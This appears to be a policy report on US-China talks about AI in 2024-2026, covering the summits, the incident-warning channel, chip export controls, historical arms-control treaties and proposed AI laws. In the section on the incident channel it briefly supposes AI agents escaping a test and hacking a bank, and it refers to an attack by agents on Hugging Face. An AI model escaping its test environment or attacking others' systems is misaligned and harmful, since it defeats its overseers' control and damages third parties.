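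Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment, and neither government explained in its summary of the meeting what human control would require. It also didn't change US policy, because the United States had already adopted the same position in 2022. Still, it remains the two countries' best-documented understanding on military AI, since each government included it in its own written summary.

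### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. AI was not the summit's main business. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), begins with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability".

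Specialists disagreed about what the summit meant for AI. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and thought the summit had given AI a more practical place in the two countries' strategic talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* expressed more doubt about how much the new channels for dialogue would achieve.

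One government's summary of a meeting is weak evidence of what both sides agreed. Fox News (2026) reported that the White House's account of the leaders' meeting at the summit omitted Taiwan, while China's account centred on it.

### Two versions of the September agreement

The dialogue began a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, which lasted from 23 to 25 September. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said negotiators held the session during their eighth round of trade talks. The ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, which is consistent with the earlier talks in Geneva. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the session.

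The White House published the results of the state visit in a fact sheet late on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026) described the fact sheet for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published a short bulletin the next day, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| Subject | White House, as reported by Berkowitz | Xinhua |
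|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or SI | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To discuss SI's risks and benefits | To exchange views on AI's risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Agreement on the name | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

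The two versions are almost identical apart from the name, which is good evidence that the governments agreed to the dialogue and the channel, but not that China accepted Trump's term. According to Reuters, Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but China's own statement referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The disagreement has little practical effect for now, because both terms cover all AI. It could matter if Trump's planned legal definition of "super intelligence" is narrower. An American official might then decide that an incident involving an ordinary AI model was outside the channel's scope, while Chinese officials were expecting a warning.

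Berkowitz noted a larger gap: neither government had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what a warning would contain. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered the attack, and a quick warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case, because both companies were American. Washington might see it as a domestic matter, while Beijing would want to know that the agents could attack Chinese companies next. The channel would also depend on how quickly developers told their own governments about an incident.

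The governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This work has gone further than the AI dialogue, at least in public. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications and prevention. Another group met in Shanghai later that month for talks about unsafe encounters between the two countries' forces. But a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing revealed after the state visit, was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it.

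### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

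Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. His words, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave the promise unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

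These would be very different rules. If humans had to take part in every military decision, an armed drone could not choose and attack a target on its own. If they only had to approve the start of a major operation, a general could order an offensive and leave thousands of targeting decisions to software. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, also raises the question of whether a commander would approve an operation as a whole or confirm each strike.

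China's published account was more cautious. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry said that both countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. This is consistent with what Bessent said but does not confirm it. It also resembles what Xi said in Shanghai in July, so he may have only restated his usual position. VOA found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

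The lack of detail would matter most in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. A human would still be involved, but might do little more than press a button.

Trump gave a vaguer account of the meeting. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

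Trump and Xi put other promises in writing on the same day. They also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three agreed on a four-point declaration covering nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, but not AI. Ozimek (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that the three governments published nearly identical versions. Officials could evidently have written a sentence about AI and military decisions if Trump and Xi had wanted one.

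By itself, though, a published sentence would mainly have made it harder for the parties to disagree later about what they had promised. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no date for their promised dialogue on nuclear risks, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

### Whether the dialogue met in November

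United Daily News reported that the governments had set the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) on what the dialogue should take up next, appeared in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, and the magazine's caption still gave November as the date. As of early December, there seems to be no public account of the session, so it is unclear whether it took place, who attended or what they discussed. There is also no evidence that the incident channel is working.

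Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have postponed the session until after the leaders' next meeting. But China's commerce ministry announced the September session within days. Two days of farm trade talks ended on 24 November, and the ministry announced them the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The lack of a similar announcement about AI is mild evidence that the session was delayed or produced nothing either government wanted to publicise.

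### Chips as a bargaining matter

The two governments are still fighting over chips while they talk about shared risks. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing rules accordingly in January 2026. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department tightened its restrictions again. According to AsiaOne, the new measures also cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

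Bessent did not mention any offer to relax these controls in return for limits on AI when he described the meeting. The changes to the controls during 2026 suggest that American officials disagree about their purpose. If the controls are meant to keep China behind, selling it chips in return for a promise defeats that purpose. Tightening them just before a summit makes sense as a bargaining tactic only if China knows what it could do to have them relaxed.

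Chips may also be worth less to Beijing than Washington assumes. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200 because China is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind". Beijing may be waiting for an offer of better chips, or it may not want its companies to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. In either case, an offer of more H200s is unlikely to persuade Beijing to accept a limit on training.

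Even with a better offer, the two sides would disagree about who should act first. The United States cannot take back chips it has delivered, while China could break a promise at any time, so American negotiators would want to see limits working before they released any chips. Chinese negotiators would want the chips first. The governments could get around this by linking licences to inspections, with the United States approving a batch of chips every few months as long as the inspectors were satisfied. Neither country has yet agreed to discuss such inspections.

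For now, Beijing seems to want the talks partly to avoid new restrictions. In May, *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, judged that Xi hoped to extend the trade truce, prevent export controls and gain time. The November restrictions show that this has not worked very well, and they give Chinese officials who distrust the dialogue a reason to argue that China gets little from it.

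### Copying, Taiwan and suspicion

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. A developer can do this by asking another company's model millions of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Training the copy takes much less computing power, so distillation weakens export controls. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection and the risks of frontier models to be near the top of the agenda for the September summit.

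The dispute makes cooperation on safety harder. To compare testing methods in detail, each side would have to show which questions bring out a model's dangerous skills and how its safeguards respond. Someone could use that information to get around the safeguards or improve a copy of the model. The two countries' experts could reveal less by starting with tests for models that anyone can already download, but they would learn less about the most capable systems.

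A dispute over Taiwan could end the AI talks. In July 2024, between the meetings in Geneva and Lima, China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. It could do the same to the AI talks, even if they were going well. In September 2026 the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, urged Trump not to use arms sales or other decisions about Taiwan as leverage in any negotiation with China. If he follows that advice, American negotiators could not offer concessions on Taiwan in return for limits on AI, and China could still end the talks over the next arms sale.

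Each side also suspects the other's motives. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said in the summer that Trump wanted AI talks because he feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI, which it did in November. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China". He also said it insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times. A Chinese official could easily read the second remark as the reason for the chip restrictions.

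### A few officials in charge

Treasury Secretary Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks. Their direct access to their presidents lets them reach agreements quickly. The incident channel, for example, went from a planned topic to an announced result within about a week. But neither man is a specialist in AI or weapons, and both also handle tariffs, soybeans and a trade truce. A quarrel about any of these could push AI off the agenda. Replacing either man could do the same, and an American Treasury secretary rarely outlasts the president who appointed him.

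The arrangement also leaves out people whose cooperation an AI agreement would need. The US Commerce Department writes the chip rules, and Bessent publicly disagreed with its secretary, Howard Lutnick, over those restrictions before playing down the dispute in November. The Pentagon would have to carry out any rule about the role of humans in military decisions, but the public learned of that understanding from the Treasury secretary. The two defence ministries have their own groups on crisis communications, which would be well suited to working out the details.

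### The start of arms control, or a managed rivalry

One can read this record as the beginning of arms control. The 2024 talks in Geneva produced no agreement, but by the end of 2026 the two governments had announced a regular dialogue and a warning channel. An American administration that dislikes international regulation has revived talks that began under its predecessor, which suggests the reasons for them don't depend on who is president. The topics have also widened from nuclear weapons to serious incidents and the testing of new models. Even MIRI's plan for a complete halt includes a similar channel among its early steps. Analysts cited by CBS News thought the September measures were important because the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

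One can also read what Trump and Xi have agreed on AI as an effort to manage a rivalry that neither government intends to limit. After the Beijing summit, Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicted that future meetings would manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. All of the AI agreements so far fit that description. Two governments racing as fast as they could would still want to avoid an accidental war and to hear about a dangerous incident. When Trump announced the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

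The evidence so far suggests that the two governments are managing a rivalry. The talks have not required any developer in either country to change anything, and the promises have become broader but no firmer. In Lima both governments put a narrow promise about nuclear weapons in writing, whereas the much wider promise from Shenzhen comes from an interview with one American official. But early arms control often looks like this, and the dialogue has had little time to produce more since its first meeting in September. Governments can also move from managing a rivalry to limiting it, especially after a frightening incident, and it would then help if their officials already knew each other.

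Some possible next steps would reveal little about which view is right. A working incident channel would be useful, but even rivals with no interest in limits would want one. The two governments would give up almost nothing by publishing a joint text on humans and military decisions, so publishing it would prove little. If they still had not published it after several more meetings, that would suggest the two leaders never agreed on what it meant.

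A shared rule for each country's own developers would be much better evidence of arms control. Abiri proposes that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent already expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. The governments could go further and each require its leading companies to run the same tests, delay any model that fails, and tell the other government the result. The United States would have to give up its purely voluntary approach, China would have to reveal something about its best models, and both would have to accept that a rival's concerns could delay a product at home. A government that only wanted to manage the rivalry would have little reason to accept these terms. When Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, they could ask their officials to start drafting such a rule.

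## What past treaties show, and the part scientists played

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty regulating their nuclear competition in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima. A much more ambitious plan had failed in 1946. Governments later agreed to restrict the spread of nuclear weapons, ban biological ones and cut production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists took part in all these efforts. Some produced evidence, some advised governments privately and some appealed to the public.

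| Agreement | Early warning or proposal | Signature | How parties check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1944 | Never | International control of mines and plants, with inspections |
| Hotline | 1954 | 1963 | No inspections needed |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954 | 1963 | Each country's own instruments |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1944 | 1968 | Inspections of states without nuclear weapons |
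| Biological Weapons Convention | 1925 | 1972 | No inspections |
| Montreal Protocol | 1974 | 1987 | National reports and measurements of the air |

The starting dates are debatable. For example, governments banned the use of biological weapons in 1925, but Britain did not propose a separate treaty against possessing them until 1968, less than four years before countries signed it.

### The Baruch Plan

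Scientists raised the problem of nuclear weapons before anyone had built one. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr privately warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt of an arms race. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

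The US government took up the idea of international control within months of Hiroshima. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, written mainly by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and oversee nuclear plants. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that the plan centred on uranium because nobody could make a bomb without it. Supporters of an AI treaty focus on chips for a similar reason.

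Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a senior statesman, to present the plan to the United Nations. The original report had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, but Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto, according to the US Department of Energy's *International control*. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was in place, while the Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its uranium at the start. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two cards, secrecy about their uranium and about their scientific progress, and would have to show both before they knew whether the Americans would go on with the game. Moscow proposed disarmament first and controls later. The United States and China would have the same argument about whether chips or limits on training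 should come first.

Ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan. A fairer offer would probably have failed too. Joseph Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his diplomat Andrei Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have been thorough enough for Washington without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its existence. Many American officials were also content to wait because they expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

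American scientists had great prestige with the public but little influence over Truman, who called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist". They spent much of 1946 campaigning for civilian rather than military control of domestic atomic energy, and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared. In Moscow, the scientific adviser Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all inspection. Soviet diplomats soon added inspections to their proposals, but kept them within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Skobeltsyn's advice may have improved how Soviet policy was presented without changing its aim.

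The experts also made technical mistakes. Oppenheimer hoped that mixing another isotope into reactor fuel would make it useless for bombs, but it didn't. By the 1950s prospectors had found so much uranium that controlling every mine was no longer practical. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, therefore got the narrower job of inspecting nuclear material instead of owning it. A treaty that depends on scarce AI chips could become outdated in the same way.

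### The hotline and the test ban

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow is the closest precedent for the AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Preliminary discussions on preventing a surprise attack had begun in 1954, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made a direct link urgent. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* gives the hotline's purpose as reducing the risk of nuclear war through accident, miscalculation or surprise attack. Neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors. The test ban followed within seven weeks, but it had already been under discussion for eight years, so the hotline is weak evidence that small steps lead to larger ones.

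Public concern about nuclear tests grew out of research on fallout, the radioactive material that explosions in the open air spread over long distances. The British physicist Joseph Rotblat began studying fallout in 1954 and calculated that the United States had greatly understated its radioactivity. Press coverage of his findings increased public anger, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling collected signatures from 2,000 American scientists in two weeks for an appeal to end testing.

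In December 1958 the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, began collecting children's baby teeth. Its booklet *Baby Tooth Survey* explained that strontium-90 from fallout behaves like calcium, so it passes from soil to plants, cows and milk, and then into children's bones. The research suggested that children born in the city in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. The physician Eric Reiss presented results from the study to the US Senate in support of the treaty.

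The evidence alone did not settle the matter. Higuchi argues in *Political Fallout* that fallout became unacceptable through a worldwide political struggle over uncertain science. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a Gallup poll in July 1961 found that Americans still favoured testing by two to one, two years after researchers had found radioactive deposits in American wheat and milk.

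Other scientists worked on how to detect cheating. In 1958 an international conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. Dwight Eisenhower then agreed to negotiate, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for nearly three years. But instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year, while American negotiators asked for eight to ten.

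At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested getting around this with automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". The Pugwash conferences were private meetings on disarmament between researchers from both blocs. The proposal gave American and Soviet leaders something to discuss but did not solve the problem. Khrushchev welcomed it, but John F. Kennedy replied that his own scientists wanted far more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had mentioned, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

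In July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection, and the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. They then agreed in only ten days to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Khrushchev was ready to sign once Soviet scientists had shown that they could improve weapons by testing underground, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*. Kennedy won the support of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising extensive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

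The treaty reduced fallout, and the average level of strontium-90 in baby teeth halved within four years, according to the History News Network. But France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, and underground testing continued for three more decades. Kimball and Boese think ending the most visible harm also weakened public pressure for a complete ban. Governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

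An AI treaty on this model would limit something each country can observe for itself, such as very large data centres. It might be easier to agree on than a treaty with inspections, but developers could move their work to smaller sites, much as weapons designers moved their tests underground.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union next agreed to restrict other countries' access to nuclear weapons. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk began exploring an agreement in December 1962, but the Soviet Union was unenthusiastic, partly because it was suspicious of NATO. By 1968 both wanted to stop more countries, including West Germany, from getting the bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states could keep their nuclear weapons if they promised to negotiate disarmament. The others gave up the option of having them in return for help with nuclear energy and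 some assurance that their neighbours would do the same.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA inspects nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons. Finke thinks these states accepted this unprecedented control because people at the time believed so strongly in the danger of nuclear war. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban crisis would lead to nuclear war at at least one in three. But the treaty doesn't require the nuclear powers to accept the same inspections, so it is poor evidence that the United States and China would let inspectors into their most advanced data centres.

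Scientists warned in official American reports as early as 1944 that other countries could soon build the atomic bomb. Their later contribution was mostly technical. In the mid-1960s Bob Keepin, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, started a programme to develop ways to measure nuclear material without damaging it, and all IAEA inspectors now train at Los Alamos. But inspectors did not discover Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, even though parts of it were at sites they had visited. The IAEA then sought wider access, but not every country has agreed to it.

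In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, along with American and Soviet protection of allies and the cost of building a bomb. The United States and China could similarly agree to keep dangerous AI capabilities from everyone else, but this would not restrain the two countries most likely to develop them.

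### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons, largely because they thought they were giving up little. That makes it a weaker precedent for prohibiting superintelligence than the scope of its ban suggests. Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, after officials concluded that the weapons were unreliable and that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, had privately argued for ending the programme.

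The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then expanded its secret programme, using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. Historians credit a leading Soviet biochemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, with persuading the government to use new genetic methods for weapons, so scientific advice also helped to undermine the treaty. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson considered their explanation plausible in the 1980s. He and his colleagues could not investigate in Russia until the 1990s, when they established that the anthrax had spread through the air.

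Western governments learned much more about the programme when one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would not detect cheating and could expose its biodefence and commercial secrets.

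Secret AI research could resemble the Soviet programme more than a nuclear test, since it might take place in ordinary laboratories and look like legal work. Without some form of inspection, a government could sign a ban on it to improve its reputation and continue the research.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators and spray cans, and chemists initially considered them exceptionally safe. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists took the warning seriously but could not yet detect the predicted loss of ozone. The scientific consensus in 1978, according to a description quoted by Maureen Christie of the University of Melbourne, was that CFCs were a "potentially serious, but as yet unconfirmed, danger". The United States still banned most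 CFC spray cans that year.

In 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that set no limits on CFCs. Shortly afterwards Joseph Farman's team at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer. The Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on saving the ozone layer* calls this discovery a "stunning confirmation" of Molina and Rowland's hypothesis. That is too strong for 1985, because other explanations were still possible. Aircraft measurements in the Antarctic provided the crucial evidence that chlorine was responsible only around the time governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) also describes major changes in scientific understanding after the protocol was adopted. Governments had acted before the evidence was complete, relying in part on a large international assessment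 coordinated by NASA.

The main rivals in the negotiations were the United States and the European Community. American companies already faced restrictions at home and wanted their competitors to face them too, while British and French producers resisted. *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013) counts 24 countries and the Community among the original signatories, which agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries got ten extra years, and the parties restricted trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty. After new scientific assessments, the parties moved from cuts to a complete phase-out.

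Governments report their production and trade, and scientists can compare these reports with measurements of the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. The protocol also covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that don't damage ozone but warm the climate. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) credits the protocol with also delaying climate tipping points.

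### How much the scientists mattered

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas explained the Montreal Protocol through the work of an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share a diagnosis of a problem and a policy for solving it, and who advise several governments. He argued that this community informed governments and manufacturers and helped them write their policies. By influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, its members also changed the choices facing other countries and companies.

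UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists officials at the US State Department as members of that community, alongside the researchers Rowland, Molina and Farman. One of the officials, Richard Benedick, led the American negotiators. Unlike the atomic scientists of 1946, the ozone scientists therefore had an ally among the negotiators.

Critics think commercial interests better explain the Montreal Protocol. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) argues that the problem suited a technological solution, which made companies central to the outcome. He objects to accounts in which governments set standards and industry merely adapts. On this view, CFC producers could accept a treaty because they expected to sell the replacements.

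The British and French governments resisted limits despite having access to the same science, which supports Falkner's argument. But DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 and resumed its search in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. Without the scientists, companies would have had little reason to develop alternatives to a profitable product. Governments considered limits because of the research, and the prospect of substitutes helps explain why they could agree so quickly.

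Scientists' evidence was most persuasive when others could check it. Anyone with the right equipment could measure strontium in teeth or chlorine in the air, but the physicists' warning of an arms race was a forecast and couldn't be checked in the same way. The influence of private advice depended more on whether a leader wanted to hear it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounts that Oppenheimer's career as an adviser ended in 1954, after he had opposed developing thermonuclear bombs. Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* describes how elite physicists later used their influence to press for arms control, culminating in the 1963 treaty. Public appeals could make a problem hard for politicians to ignore, but campaigners had little control over the terms. Those who wanted to end nuclear testing got a treaty that stopped most fallout but allowed some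 testing to continue.

### How far AI is comparable

Commercial interests are a much bigger obstacle to a treaty on AI than they were to one on CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. Frontier AI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a more capable general-purpose system has no obvious substitute. Specialised systems could do some of the same work, but companies would still lose the product they most want to build.

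Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that more nuclear weapons add little military value once a country can retaliate after any attack, but see no obvious level at which better AI stops being useful. A government that expects to benefit from every improvement has less reason to accept a freeze, unless it already believes that nobody could control the resulting AI.

The small number of actors is more encouraging. Three governments negotiated the test ban, and a small group of companies made most of the world's CFCs. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier training, but each government would have to control its own companies to keep its side of the agreement.

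An activity's visibility matters as much as the number of people doing it. Nobody can hide a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from distant instruments, but a biological weapons laboratory may look like a vaccine plant. AI falls between the two. Satellites can find a large data centre, but detection will become more like searching for a secret laboratory as developers need fewer chips.

Experts on AI also disagree more deeply than ozone researchers did. Molina and Rowland's critics could test a specific chemical theory by measuring the stratosphere, but AI researchers have no comparable measurement to show whether superintelligence is near or whether anyone could control it. Governments sometimes act before they are certain, as the United States did when it banned CFC spray cans in 1978, but those products were easy to replace.

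Visible harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for a treaty. The Baruch Plan failed despite the destruction of Hiroshima, while governments signed the Montreal Protocol mainly to prevent damage that scientists expected. The Hugging Face attack is a concrete AI incident, but it affected a company's computers, whereas fallout from nuclear tests reached children's bones, and people can dismiss the attack as an ordinary security failure. A frightening event helps most when negotiators already have a remedy that both sides can accept.

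The speed of AI progress is the hardest difference to overcome. Nine years passed between the first fallout warnings and the test ban. At the rate the UN panel reported, the length of software task that AI agents can complete would double 15 to 27 times in nine years. But the last stage of negotiations can go quickly. The formal talks on the Montreal Protocol took about nine months, and the Moscow negotiators finished in ten days, partly because they started from an American and British draft of August 1962. Draft AI treaties could save time in the same way. But many of the devices for monitoring AI chips do not exist yet, whereas in 1963 both sides already had the instruments to detect a forbidden test.

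## What legislators have proposed, and what they could ratify

Even if negotiators finished a treaty quickly, legislators would still have to approve it or pass laws to carry it out. As of early December 2026, neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has limited how capable an AI system may become, but individual members have proposed measures ranging from compulsory testing to life imprisonment for building superintelligence.

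### What the proposals would require

The least demanding laws make developers disclose what they are doing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Congress has passed narrower laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and gives websites 48 hours to remove them (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026).

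Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has proposed compulsory testing of the most powerful AI models. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), his bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme that tests them for dangerous behaviour. Developers that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

Bernie Sanders has proposed a pause that doesn't depend on testing models. His March bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Developers could still train models in the data centres they already have, so the bill would slow the growth of computing power more than it would slow current work.

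The British government has rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off an AI model in an emergency. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that such a power would work only if countries agreed when and how to use it. That is true of a model with copies in several countries, but a government could still shut down a data centre on its own territory.

| Requirement | Example | Status in early December 2026 |
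|---|---|---|
| Transparency and incident reports | California's SB 53 | In force |
| Independent testing | Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | In a Senate committee |
| Government approval before release | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Before Congress |
| Emergency shutdown | British "kill switch" | The government said no |
| Pause | Sanders's halt to data centre construction | In a Senate committee |
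| Prohibition | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Before Parliament, without government support |
| Duty to seek an international agreement | Both bills to ban superintelligence | Before Congress and Parliament |

All the American bills in the table will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

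Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

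The definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between the first summary and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, included any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Press reports on the bill mention only systems that exceed human ability. A ban on systems that match people would apply sooner, and a prosecutor might argue that some existing models already match people across a broad range of tasks.

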